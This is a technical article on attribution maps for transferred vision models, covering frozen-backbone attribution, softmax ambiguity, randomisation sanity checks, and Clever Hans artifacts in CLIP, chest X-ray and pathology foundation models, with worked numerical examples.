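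| Grad-CAM | Activations and gradients at one convolutional layer | Where are the channels active that raise this class's score? |

Sarpong and Commey conclude that disagreement between two maps is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share such choices. All four methods date from 2015 to 2017, but researchers still study attribution on pretrained networks. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), for example, compares 13 attribution methods on eight convolutional and transformer backbones.

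### Attribution through a frozen backbone

For a transferred model, the function to explain is head(backbone(x)). With a linear head, the score for a class is

f(x) = w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + … + wₘhₘ(x) + c

where h₁ to hₘ are the backbone's internal features and w₁ to wₘ are the weights that the new head has learned. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the integrated gradients are

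IGᵢ(f) = w₁IGᵢ(h₁) + w₂IGᵢ(h₂) + … + wₘIGᵢ(hₘ)

The final map is therefore a weighted sum of maps that the backbone already determines. Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) note in *How to Probe* that the same is true of most attribution methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation. It is also true of SHAP if the definition of an unknown feature stays fixed. Grad-CAM is a partial exception because it sets negative values to zero after computing the weighted sum.

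A small example shows how tightly this can bind the head. Suppose the backbone supplies a single internal feature,

h = 3x₁ + 0.5x₂

and the new head multiplies it by 2. The score is 6x₁ + x₂. For the input (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), the score is 7 and the attributions are 6 and 1. Integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and SHAP with this baseline all agree. With any other head weight w, the attributions are 3w and 0.5w, so x₁ always gets six times as much as x₂.

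This holds even if the target task depends only on x₂. Suppose the head has to predict x₂, and both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1. If they are uncorrelated, the best weight is about 0.05, and the prediction explains only 3% of the variation in x₂. The engineer would see from the low accuracy that something was wrong. If the correlation is 0.9, x₁ can substitute for x₂, as the dog feature did for Bob, and the accuracy would not reveal the problem. The 6:1 map still correctly shows that the model relies mostly on x₁, but only someone who already knows that x₂ is the relevant feature would recognize this as a problem.

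A backbone with more internal features gives the head more freedom. If it also supplies h₂ = x₁ + x₂, the head can compute

−0.4(3x₁ + 0.5x₂) + 1.2(x₁ + x₂) = x₂

and the attribution to x₁ falls to zero. Real backbones have hundreds of internal features, so a completely fixed ratio is an extreme case. Cancelling an unwanted input is also harder in a real network, because the maps of the internal features change from one photograph to the next while the head's weights stay the same. Weights that cancel the lawn in one picture may not cancel it in another.

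An input map also leaves out which transferred features produced the score. A variant of integrated gradients called conductance, which Sarpong and Commey describe, assigns credit to internal features instead. With a linear head, the credit for hⱼ is simply

wⱼ × [hⱼ(x) − hⱼ(x′)]

In the last example, at the input (1, 1), the first internal feature contributes −1.4 and the second contributes 2.4. The input map has a score of 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so it doesn't show these two contributions or that they partly cancel.

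These constraints apply to a frozen backbone. Full fine-tuning can change the internal features and therefore their maps. Even with the same frozen backbone, Gairola and colleagues found that the maps depend strongly on how the head is trained.

### Alice's and Bob's maps

Sundararajan and colleagues based their method on formal requirements because they couldn't find an experiment that separated a fault in the model from a fault in the attribution method. If an attribution map for "dog" highlights the lawn, the network may be using the lawn, or the map may be wrong. The joined digits that Mohamud and Brink used to study transfer make this easier to judge, because Alice's label is always the left digit, Bob's is always the right one, and at β = 0 neither digit carries information about the other.

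They computed integrated gradients with a black baseline for the convolutional networks, in which Bob had retrained only the output layer. They mapped the attributions for individual images. They also took 1,000 images from each combination of handwritten digits and house numbers, averaged the attributions over the left and right halves of every image, and plotted the averages as histograms.

The histograms for Alice's network agreed with her maps, since the histograms of the two halves were separate at β = 0 and overlapped at β = 1. For Bob's network, they overlapped even at β = 0. His maps showed that the new output layer responded to the right-hand digit but also kept most of the response to the left-hand one. Mohamud and Brink think this was probably because Bob could do little to adapt the network. This fits the weighted sum above, since he could only recombine internal features that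 Alice had trained to recognize the left-hand digit.

The researchers generated the data themselves, so the result supports a stronger conclusion than an attribution map normally would. At β = 0 the left digit cannot help Bob, so if his network uses it, the network is using an irrelevant feature. Alice's network also provides a rough control when both digits are handwritten, because the two halves are then interchangeable. Her network, trained from scratch on one half, learned to ignore the other, while Bob's did not, which suggests the inherited backbone is the cause. Her maps also make it less likely that integrated gradients simply highlights every visible digit.

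Bob's map alone could not have shown whether the left digit was a useful clue, or whether the response to it came from Alice's training or from Bob's own data. One would expect the map to highlight both digits at β = 1, where the left digit is a perfectly good clue, and also at β = 0, where it is useless. Even with the ground truth, the histograms don't show how often the left digit changes the prediction. Replacing that digit with another and counting the changed predictions would measure this directly.

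The researchers also computed maps for the fully connected networks in their zero-initialisation test, in which all of Alice's weights for the right half of a pair of handwritten digits started at zero. With the usual random start, her network used the right half even at β = 0, but with the zero start it ignored most of that half.

Her accuracy results suggest that the difference in the maps was real, although the gains were small. At β = 0, the zero start improved accuracy by 0.1 to 1.7 percentage points in all four combinations of digits, as one would expect if the irrelevant digit had been interfering. At β = 1, where the right digit is useful, accuracy changed by about 0.2 points at most, sometimes up and sometimes down.

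Yet Bob did far better than chance with the backbone from the zero start, so the backbone must have encoded something about the right digit, even though Alice's map showed little use of it. Her map shows what contributes to her score. A new head can give much more weight to internal features that her head barely used, so an engineer who checks only the source model's maps may underestimate what the backbone can pass on.

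### Predicting which models transfer well

Researchers have also used attribution maps to choose a source model before transfer. In *Deep Model Transferability from Attribution Maps*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2019) assumed that two models are good candidates for transfer if they respond to the same parts of an image. For each of about 1,000 unlabelled images, they computed an attribution map for every unit in each model's representation, averaged each model's maps, and compared the averages between models.

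The method was tested on 20 models from Taskonomy, an earlier project that had measured transfer between visual tasks by training every combination. For each target task, the three source models that the method ranked highest were compared with Taskonomy's five best sources. About 85% of the models it ranked highest were among those five. The comparison took about 20 hours on one graphics processor, while Taskonomy took thousands of hours.

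This use of attribution maps does not seem to have lasted. *Benchmarking Transferability* describes a move from comparing source and target labels to measuring the backbone's features and, more recently (2025), how well those features separate the target classes. None of the eight widely adopted methods listed in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (2025) uses attribution maps, nor do any of the five standard methods in *Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation* (2026), which all work from frozen features.

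One likely reason is that Song and colleagues' method needs a model already trained on the target task, whereas an engineer choosing a backbone usually has only some labelled target data. Feature-based scores can use those labels to test whether the representation contains what the task needs. Similar maps show only that two models respond to the same regions, and two models can respond to the same face for entirely different reasons.

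## How the new output layer affects attribution maps

In experiments by Gairola and colleagues, the loss used to train a linear head on a frozen backbone affected attribution maps more than the method used to pretrain the backbone. The head had this effect even though it holds a small share of the network's parameters and can only reweight the feature maps that the backbone produces.

### One backbone, two heads

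The researchers froze backbones pretrained in five ways: with labels, with captions (CLIP), and with neither (MoCo v2, BYOL and DINO). They trained two linear heads on each backbone to recognise the ImageNet classes. One head used cross-entropy, the usual loss, which works on probabilities that sum to 1 across the classes. The other used binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. They then computed attribution maps with a range of methods.

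Their main measure was a grid test. They joined pictures of different classes into one image, computed the attribution map for one class, and recorded the share of positive attribution that fell on the picture of that class. A map spread evenly over the image would score 25% on a grid of four pictures and 11% on a grid of nine. The table gives results for layer-wise relevance propagation on ResNet-50.

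| Pretraining | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, binary | Grid score, cross-entropy | Grid score, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 67.5% | 66.9% | 50% | 80% |
| BYOL | 70.1% | 69.3% | 48% | 66% |
| DINO | 71.2% | 70.6% | 52% | 92% |
| With labels | 75.5% | 75.6% | 9% | 32% |

Accuracy hardly changed, but the maps became much better localised. For CLIP, the grid score rose from 19% to 51%. Integrated gradients improved too, and so did a method designed for vision transformers, by 4 to 16 points. But Grad-CAM showed no consistent gain on ordinary backbones pretrained without labels, and its maps became more diffuse with MoCo v2 and BYOL.

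Gairola and colleagues also tried heads with two or three layers. The best results came from B-cos layers, which multiply each unit's output by a power of the cosine between its input and its weights. With the power set to 1, a cosine of 0.5 halves the unit's output, so training favours weights that line up with the input. Replacing the linear head on DINO with a three-layer B-cos head raised accuracy from 70.6% to 73.1% and the grid score for integrated gradients from 70% to 89%. Ordinary three-layer heads also improved accuracy, but their grid scores on ImageNet fell.

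Better localisation doesn't always mean a more correct map, because if a network relies on the background, a correct map should highlight the background. The two losses also produce different classifiers, so part of the gain could come from heads that use different features. The researchers avoided both problems in one comparison by constructing two heads that give identical predictions for every image. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored 65.7% with one head and 11.9% with the other, a gap that can't come from a difference in what the model does.

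### Why softmax leaves the map undetermined

The cause is the softmax function, which turns class scores into probabilities. If h is the representation and w_c is the weight vector for class c, then

P(class c) = exp(w_c·h) / Σₖ exp(wₖ·h)

Adding the same vector v to the weights of every class changes each score by v·h. This multiplies the softmax numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(v·h), which cancels. The probabilities stay the same for every input, but the contribution of each internal feature to each score changes.

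Suppose the representation is (1, 1), where the first number responds to a bird and the second to the lawn behind it. The weights are (2, 0) for class 1 and (0, 1) for class 2, which gives scores of 2 and 1 and a probability of 0.73 for class 1. Adding v = (−3, 3) to both weight vectors changes them to (−1, 3) and (−3, 4). The scores and the probability stay the same, but the contributions to class 1 change from 2 for the bird and 0 for the lawn to −1 and 3. An engineer checking whether the transferred model relies on the lawn would conclude from the original weights that it does not, and from the new weights that the lawn is the only feature supporting class 1.

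The scores stayed the same here only because v·h is zero. For the representation (1, 2), the original head gives both classes a score of 2 and the new head gives both a score of 5, but each class still has a probability of 0.5 under either head.

Since the map for a class is a weighted sum of the backbone's maps, adding v to every class's weights adds the same map to every class's map. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, prove more generally that, for a relative of Grad-CAM whose values add up to the class score, any map can be added to every class's map without changing the prediction. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels but only 49 grid cells, so for a single photograph some choice of v will usually produce almost any shared map. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) describes the same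 distortion one channel at a time. Adding a constant to a channel's weight for every class makes that channel more prominent in the heatmap and leaves the output unchanged.

Binary cross-entropy removes this freedom because it computes a loss for each score separately. For the earlier representation (1, 2), with class 1 as the correct answer, the softmax loss is 0.69 with both heads. The binary loss is 2.25 for scores of 2 and 2 but 5.01 for scores of 5 and 5, because the second head assigns a higher probability to the wrong class. Training with this loss therefore discourages scores that rise for every class at once.

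Gairola and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about why ordinary heads give diffuse maps. Their pair of equivalent heads proves that the ambiguity exists, but not that training produces a large common map. There is some reason to doubt that it does. For one example, the gradient of the softmax loss with respect to wₖ is

(pₖ − tₖ) h

where pₖ is the predicted probability and tₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. The probabilities sum to 1 and so do the labels, so these gradients add up to zero across the classes. Plain gradient descent therefore never moves the average of the weight vectors. It stays where the random start put it, usually close to zero, and weight decay shrinks it further.

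If the average is close to zero, the diffuse maps need another explanation. Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between class scores, so a head trained with it can rely on features that many related classes share, such as fur, as long as other features separate those classes. Binary cross-entropy, however, penalises a high "spaniel" score on every other furry animal. Maps of score differences for the heads trained with cross-entropy would help to tell these explanations apart, because a map common to all classes cancels between any two classes, while the contribution of fur mostly cancels when the classes are similar.

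### Explaining a difference between classes

In the example with the bird and the lawn, the contributions to the difference between the two scores are

(2, 0) − (0, 1) = (2, −1) with the first head, and

(−1, 3) − (−3, 4) = (2, −1) with the second.

The added vector cancels, so both heads now give the same attributions. The bird contributes 2 more to class 1 than to class 2, and the lawn contributes 1 more to class 2 than to class 1.

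Setpal and Liu prove that such difference maps are unique in this sense and that they determine the probability. If D(c, k) is the sum of the map for class c minus the map for class k, then

P(class c) = 1 / Σₖ exp(−D(c, k))

In the example, D is 0 for class 1 against itself and 1 against class 2, which gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73, as before. The map of a single class determines only that class's score, which gives no information about the probability until the other scores are known. Some methods train a network to ignore the background by penalising attribution there. With single-class maps, the network could satisfy the penalty by changing the common map while still using the background. Setpal and Liu therefore apply their penalty to the differences.

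Explaining a difference between class scores requires choosing a rival class. With two classes there is only one possible rival, and a model with a single output score for a yes-or-no question has no common map to remove. With more classes, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, consider subtracting the average of the other scores, the highest of them, or a smooth compromise between the two. They recommend the average when there are many classes, because the highest rival score varies more and makes the maps noisy. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) lets the user name a target class and a rival, then shows which concepts favour each. Different evidence separates a spaniel from a wolf than from a teapot, so this approach seems best when the engineer is investigating a particular confusion.

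On ordinary networks, Piland and colleagues found that subtracting the average gives the same maps as Grad-CAM. The argument about gradients predicts this when the weight vectors of the C classes sum to zero. The other scores then add up to minus the score of class c (ignoring any constants in the head), so subtracting their average multiplies that score by C/(C − 1) and the map keeps its shape. The ambiguity may therefore do little harm in a normally trained network. Explaining the difference is still safer, because nobody can tell from the predictions how large the common map is.

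Another option is to explain the probability itself. Its gradient is

∇P(class c) = P(class c) × Σₖ P(class k) × ∇(score c − score k)

which is a weighted average of differences. If the network gives a spaniel 70%, a wolf 29% and a teapot 1%, the difference from the wolf counts 29 times as much as the difference from the teapot. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) supports this reading of gradients taken from the probability. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues for probabilities on the ground that training sets targets for them and not for the scores. A drawback is that the gradient almost vanishes when the network is confident.

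Whether to use probabilities or raw scores also depends on the attribution method. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tested maps on networks with planted triggers, where the right location is known. It recommends probabilities for Grad-CAM and its relatives, but raw scores for integrated gradients and other gradient methods, which located the trigger better with raw scores. The gap narrowed as the number of classes grew. This is evidence against the theory, although finding a trigger is a different test from explaining why a network chose one class over another.

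The ambiguity may also affect Bob's maps of the joined digits. If they are maps of a single class's score, part of the response to the left-hand digit could be the same for all ten classes and so have no effect on his model's predictions. A map of the difference between two class scores would remove that shared part and show how much of the response remains.

### Maps that ignore the top layers

Some attribution methods produce maps that hardly change when the head does. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests. The first, which revealed this problem, replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, either from the output layer down or one layer at a time, and compares the maps before and after. The second trains a new network on shuffled labels until it has memorised them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the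 true labels. A map that stays the same in either test cannot explain what the network learned.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, but guided backpropagation failed. It discards negative values as it sends the gradient back through the network, which gives sharp, attractive pictures. These pictures stayed almost the same even when every layer had random weights, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained model.

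After the top layers of an ImageNet network were randomized, the rank correlation between the old and new integrated gradients attributions fell to about zero, but the outline of the bird in the photograph was still visible. The outline remains because the method assigns exactly zero to any pixel that matches the black baseline, whatever the weights are. A white digit on a black background will therefore produce a digit-shaped map even in an untrained network. So the shapes visible in Mohamud and Brink's maps of handwritten digits mean little, and the evidence is in how the values differ between networks and between halves of the image.

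*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) repeated the first test on VGG-16 with more methods. Several methods that modify the backward pass, including guided backpropagation and one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, were insensitive to the weights of the higher layers. These methods all mainly add up positive contributions.

A small calculation shows how this erases the influence of the head. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 0.6 of its credit to the neuron directly below and 0.4 to the other one. If the head gives all the credit to the first neuron, the shares after one, two and three layers are

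(0.6, 0.4), (0.52, 0.48), (0.504, 0.496)

If the head gives it all to the second neuron, the shares after three layers are (0.496, 0.504), which is nearly the same map as the opposite head produces. If the 0.4 is really a negative contribution and the method keeps the sign, the results after three layers are (0.504, −0.496) and (−0.496, 0.504), so the two heads are easy to tell apart.

This is a serious problem for transfer because engineers most often retrain the higher layers. In linear probing, only the head is trained on the target task. A map that doesn't depend on the head would look almost the same for Alice's dog detector, Bob's scene classifier, or a head filled with random numbers. Such a map could highlight the tumour on a tissue slide and reassure a pathologist without being evidence that the new head uses the tumour.

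The problem persists with newer methods. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) re-initialised the last three layers of VGG-16, the fully connected layers that turn convolutional features into a prediction. On two measures, the new SplitLRP maps had a similarity of 0.99 to 1.00 to the originals, compared with about 0.19 to 0.42 for maps from the saliency method.

An engineer can apply the same test to a transferred model by re-initialising only the new head and computing the map again. If the map hardly changes, it is useless for questions about the target task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends treating randomised networks as the null hypothesis for interpretability findings, though it considers this a minimal requirement. It also suggests re-initialising single blocks to find which part of the network a finding depends on.

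A map that changes when the weights are randomised may still mislead. As Sarpong and Commey put it, randomisation tests are necessary but not sufficient. With softmax, a new head can alter a map through a vector common to all the class weights, which has no effect on the predictions. A useful map has to change when the predictions would change and stay the same when they would not, but randomising the weights tests only the first requirement.

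### Does the test judge the method or the data?

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists weight randomisation as an established metric. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the outcome depends on the images as well as the method. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so the map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and the map for a random network may do so too. Similar maps could then both be correct, and their similarity would not be evidence against the method.

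They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should ignore part of the image. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from one group of five classes, which included espresso. The other photograph came from a second group of five and was irrelevant to the label. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on these pairs to about 77% accuracy, then compared its maps with those of the original pretrained network and a random network. In the examples they show, the maps from the pretrained and random networks highlighted both photographs, while those from the fine-tuned network highlighted only the relevant one. This held for both plain gradients and guided backpropagation, which had failed in 2018.

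The objection correctly shows that guided backpropagation can reflect a network's having learned a new task, so the claim that it is independent of the model was too strong. But fine-tuning normally changes the lower layers as well as the head, so this result is compatible with the finding that such methods are insensitive to the higher layers. Settling the question for linear probing would require freezing the ResNet-18 backbone, training only a head on the paired photographs, and checking whether guided backpropagation still highlights the espresso.

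Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should use a map that is independent of the model. They argue more broadly that both methods pass on well-chosen tasks, so the test is too weak to choose between them. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises the order in which researchers randomise the layers. *Hidden Monotonicity* acknowledges this criticism and treats the test as one diagnostic among several.

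### Pretrained and from-scratch networks compared

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested whether pretraining changes how much attribution maps depend on a network's weights. They trained one ResNet-50 from scratch on photographs of pets and started another from ImageNet weights, using linear probing before full fine-tuning. They then re-initialised ten randomly chosen layers in each network and measured the change in the maps as 1 minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps.

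| Method | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Shuffling image patches | 0.86 | 0.99 |

Cedro and Chlebus conclude that pretraining strengthens the link between the maps and the learned weights. The difference is large and appears with every method, but they tested only one architecture and one dataset, with 32 images in each of three runs. Their results also don't show which learned weights matter. The ten layers came from anywhere in the network, so the pretrained network's maps may depend mostly on what it learned from ImageNet and only slightly on what it learned about pets. Randomising the head and the backbone separately would distinguish the two.

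Maps that depended more strongly on the weights were not consistently better at locating the relevant region. Cedro and Chlebus compared pretrained and from-scratch networks in 60 tests, covering two architectures, three datasets, five attribution methods and two measures of localisation. Half showed no significant difference. Pretrained networks did better in 15 and networks trained from scratch did at least as well in the other 15, mostly by small margins. Some of these tests deserve little weight because one pretrained network failed to converge on two of the datasets.

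The scores were also low in absolute terms. One measure selects as many top-ranked pixels as the annotated region contains and calculates the share that fall inside it. In the pet photographs, the animal fills about 30% of the image, so a random ranking would score about 0.30. Integrated gradients scored 0.34 for the network trained from scratch and 0.36 for the pretrained one. On chest X-rays with a collapsed lung, pretraining raised the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.87, but the localisation score was about 0.02 for both networks. The annotated region covers only 1.4% of these images on average, so small errors of position can lower the score sharply. Even so, these maps show no sign that the more accurate network was better at finding the collapse.

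## Artifacts that foundation models pass to many tasks

An artifact is a by-product of how people made or collected the images, such as a watermark or a scanner's colour cast. If a foundation model's representation depends heavily on an artifact, all the tasks that use the representation may inherit the dependence. An engineer can compute the attribution maps described so far only after choosing a target task and training a head for it, but most of a foundation model's tasks don't exist yet when its developers release it. Researchers have therefore examined the representation itself, either by explaining why two images have similar representations or by checking whether images from the same hospital lie close together in it.

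### Explaining a similarity

A simple measure of how similar a backbone makes two images x and x′ is the dot product of their representations:

similarity(x, x′) = h₁(x)h₁(x′) + h₂(x)h₂(x′) + … + hₘ(x)hₘ(x′)

It requires no labels and no head. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, explain this number with BiLRP, an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation. Where the original method divides one score among the features of one input, BiLRP divides a similarity among pairs of features, one from each image. It first computes an ordinary map for every internal feature in both images, then multiplies the maps and adds up the products:

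B(i, j) = Σₖ Rᵢ(hₖ, x) × Rⱼ(hₖ, x′)

Here Rᵢ(hₖ, x) is the share of hₖ(x) that the ordinary method assigns to input feature i. If each map sums to the value of its internal feature, the pair scores sum to the similarity.

Suppose two numbers describe a chest X-ray: t for the text printed on it and l for signs of disease in the lungs. The backbone computes

h₁ = 3t + l and h₂ = l

Two X-rays with t = 1 and l = 1 both have the representation (4, 1), so their similarity is 16 + 1 = 17. In both images the map for h₁ is (3, 1) and the map for h₂ is (0, 1), which gives these pair scores:

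| | Text in second X-ray | Lungs in second X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Text in first X-ray | 9 | 3 |
| Lungs in first X-ray | 3 | 2 |

The shared text accounts for 9 of the 17 points and the shared disease for only 2. A real image of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 positions, so two such images have about 2.5 billion pairs of positions. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore add up the scores within patches and draw lines between the patches that contribute most.

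Similarities matter for later tasks because a linear head depends on them. Since training only adds multiples of the inputs to a linear classifier's weights, a linear head trained from zero on a frozen backbone is a weighted sum of the training images' representations. Its score for a new image is therefore

f(x) = c₁ similarity(x₁, x) + … + cₙ similarity(xₙ, x) + b

where x₁ to xₙ are the training images. A support vector machine, the linear classifier that Kauffmann and colleagues trained on their X-rays, has the same form. If text makes the X-rays of sick patients similar, text will tend to raise the score for disease.

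The head can still avoid this, because training sets the numbers c₁ to cₙ. In the example, a head that gives h₁ a weight of 0 and h₂ a weight of 1 responds only to the lungs, although text dominates the similarity. BiLRP shows which input features are prominent in the representation before anyone trains a head. Future heads may rely on those features, but each head still has to be checked.

### Text on chest X-rays

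Kauffmann and colleagues applied BiLRP to PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP already fine-tuned on radiology images and their captions. The target task was to detect COVID-19. To imitate the early pandemic, when few X-rays of COVID patients were available, they merged two collections. The collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had 2,597 X-rays, all negative because they were taken between 1992 and 2015. The GitHub collection, gathered from many sources, had 342 positive and 193 negative X-rays.

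The classifier looked good on the merged test set but not on its GitHub part. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases.

| Test X-rays | Accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both collections | 88.6% (balanced) | 14% |
| GitHub only | 75.2% (balanced) | 40% |
| NIH only, all negative | 100% | 0% |

The 40% figure comes from only 25 negative X-rays, 10 of them misclassified, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. The classifier made no mistakes on 45 NIH images, and that difference is too large to be chance.

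BiLRP showed that the similarity between pairs of COVID-positive X-rays came from text-like annotations on both images. Kauffmann and colleagues call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was following its owner's unintended cues. Ordinary attribution maps of the finished classifier also highlighted annotations, and the ones that counted as evidence against COVID were consistently in the upper right corner. Most of the negative training examples came from the NIH. The negative X-rays from GitHub had different annotations, so the classifier often classified them as positive.

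Both the backbone and the target data contributed to this failure. The backbone made text prominent, a tendency PubMedCLIP inherited from CLIP, according to *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an account by BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work. The target data rewarded any sign of where an X-ray came from, because every NIH image was negative. A head on another backbone might therefore have learned the same shortcut. The reported X-ray results cover only PubMedCLIP, so they can't show how much of the false-positive rate is due to the choice of backbone.

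An engineer who tested only on the merged collection would have seen 88.6% and perhaps stopped there. The usual protection is to test on data from an independent source, but only 173 (24.5%) of the 705 medical-imaging studies that Phuntsho and colleagues reviewed had confirmed validation of this kind.

### Logos, people and the pretraining method

Kauffmann and colleagues examined three general-purpose backbones, CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, to find out whether the problem was specific to X-rays. The last two learn from images without captions or labels. The target tasks were to classify ImageNet images of trucks into eight kinds and images of fish into 16 kinds.

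CLIP's similarity score for two photographs of garbage trucks came from a text logo in the lower left corner, while the SimCLR and Barlow Twins scores came from the trucks. For photographs of people holding fish, all three models responded to the people and hardly at all to the fish. CLIP responded mainly to faces, and the other two mainly to bodies.

The researchers then measured accuracy on test images where these artifacts could no longer help. For the trucks, they pasted a logo onto every image. For the fish, they kept only photographs that contained people and rebalanced the classes. They also tested a network with the same architecture but trained with labels.

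| Backbone | Trucks | Trucks, all with a logo | Fish | Fish, all with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The truck result is cleaner because the images differ only in the logo. CLIP loses 4.5 points, and no other backbone loses more than 0.6. The fish photographs with people may be harder for other reasons, such as the fish being smaller, and the 2.0 points lost by the network trained with labels roughly indicate how much harder. Barlow Twins loses 7.5 points, which is substantial by comparison. CLIP loses 2.7, hardly more than the labelled network, although BiLRP had highlighted faces as clearly for CLIP as for Barlow Twins. The prominence of faces in CLIP's similarity was evidently a poor guide to how much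 this head relied on them.

Kauffmann and colleagues explain the differences by what each pretraining method rewards. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to give similar representations to two random crops of the same picture. A person in the middle of the picture will usually appear in both crops, so the network can match them by the person, largely without using the fish. A logo in the corner often falls outside a crop, which would explain why these networks ignore it. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and text and faces often identify what a caption is about.

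They conclude that such artifacts come less from the data than from the learning method. These artifacts arise differently from the tennis balls and fences that ImageNet networks learn as labelled classes, because nobody labelled the people or the logos. But the comparison with CLIP doesn't isolate the effect of the method, since CLIP also learned from different data, namely images and captions from the internet. Comparing SimCLR or Barlow Twins with the network trained with labels gives better evidence, because all three are usually trained on ImageNet.

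### Removing the text detectors

Based on BiLRP's results, Kauffmann and colleagues repaired CLIP by removing from an early layer the feature maps that responded most strongly to text. This raised accuracy on trucks with logos from 80.5% to 85.0%, recovering the whole loss, while accuracy on the original photographs barely changed, from 85.0% to 85.2%. The reported results for the repair cover only the trucks, so it is unknown whether it would have helped with the X-rays.

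Repairing the backbone once helps all later users. The alternative is to correct each head, for example by retraining the last layer on data without the shortcut. Kauffmann and colleagues object that engineers would have to repeat this for every new task, and that a flaw may persist in a foundation model long after people know about it, because retraining is expensive.

This argument is hard to apply to text, which is an artifact in COVID detection but relevant to a system that reads road signs or checks medicine labels. A developer who removes text detectors from a general backbone also removes them for tasks nobody has yet proposed. The case for repairing the backbone is much stronger when a feature, such as which scanner digitised a tissue slide, is irrelevant to nearly every use of the model.

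### Which hospital a slide came from

Pathology laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways, so each leaves a signature on its images. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured how far this signature organises the representations of ten foundation models. They did so without attribution maps. For each image patch, they found the 50 patches with the closest representations and counted how many showed the same cancer type and how many came from the same medical centre. The robustness index is the ratio of the two totals over all patches:

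R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

A value above 1 means that cancer type influences which patches are close together more than the centre does, and a value below 1 means the opposite. The dataset had 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five centres.

Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h and the original Virchow scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. A linear classifier could identify the centre from Phikon-v2's representation with 99.3% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 83%. As with Rahbar's brain scans, this accuracy doesn't show that any prediction uses the centre. The index is slightly stronger evidence, because it measures how much the centre affects distances between images.

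Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, extended the work to 20 models and released a benchmark called PathoROB. It covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. According to BIFOLD, the models' representations revealed the hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy. The benchmark also changed the definition of the index. The old ratio counts a neighbour that shares both cancer type and centre in both totals, although such a neighbour doesn't show which of the two brought it close. The new index ignores these neighbours, along with those that share neither:

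index = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours with the same class from other centres, and OS is the number of neighbours with another class from the same centre. Suppose that, of 50 neighbours, 25 share both class and centre, 5 share only the class, 15 share only the centre, and 5 share neither. The old index is 30/40 = 0.75, and the new one is 5/20 = 0.25. The new index runs from 0 to 1, with balance at 0.5, so its scores are not comparable with those of the old index.

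*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that the 20 models scored from 0.463 to 0.877 on the new scale, and that none was free of the problem. Models with more training data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.69), as did models that had learned from images and text together.

### From close neighbours to wrong diagnoses

A representation organised by hospital matters only if it causes errors. de Jong and colleagues took patches that a nearest-neighbour classifier had assigned to the wrong cancer type and checked which hospitals the neighbours responsible for the mistake came from. They did this only for breast and colon cancer, for which they had patches from all five hospitals. If the hospital played no role, a fifth of these neighbours should have come from the same hospital as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. In most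 of its errors, therefore, the patch lay near tissue of another type from the same hospital.

Unlike a trained head, a nearest-neighbour classifier cannot reduce the influence of the hospital. Kömen and colleagues also tested trained models and found that a low index was associated with worse generalisation. One model learned that slides from a certain hospital were usually healthy, and it confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch from that hospital as normal.

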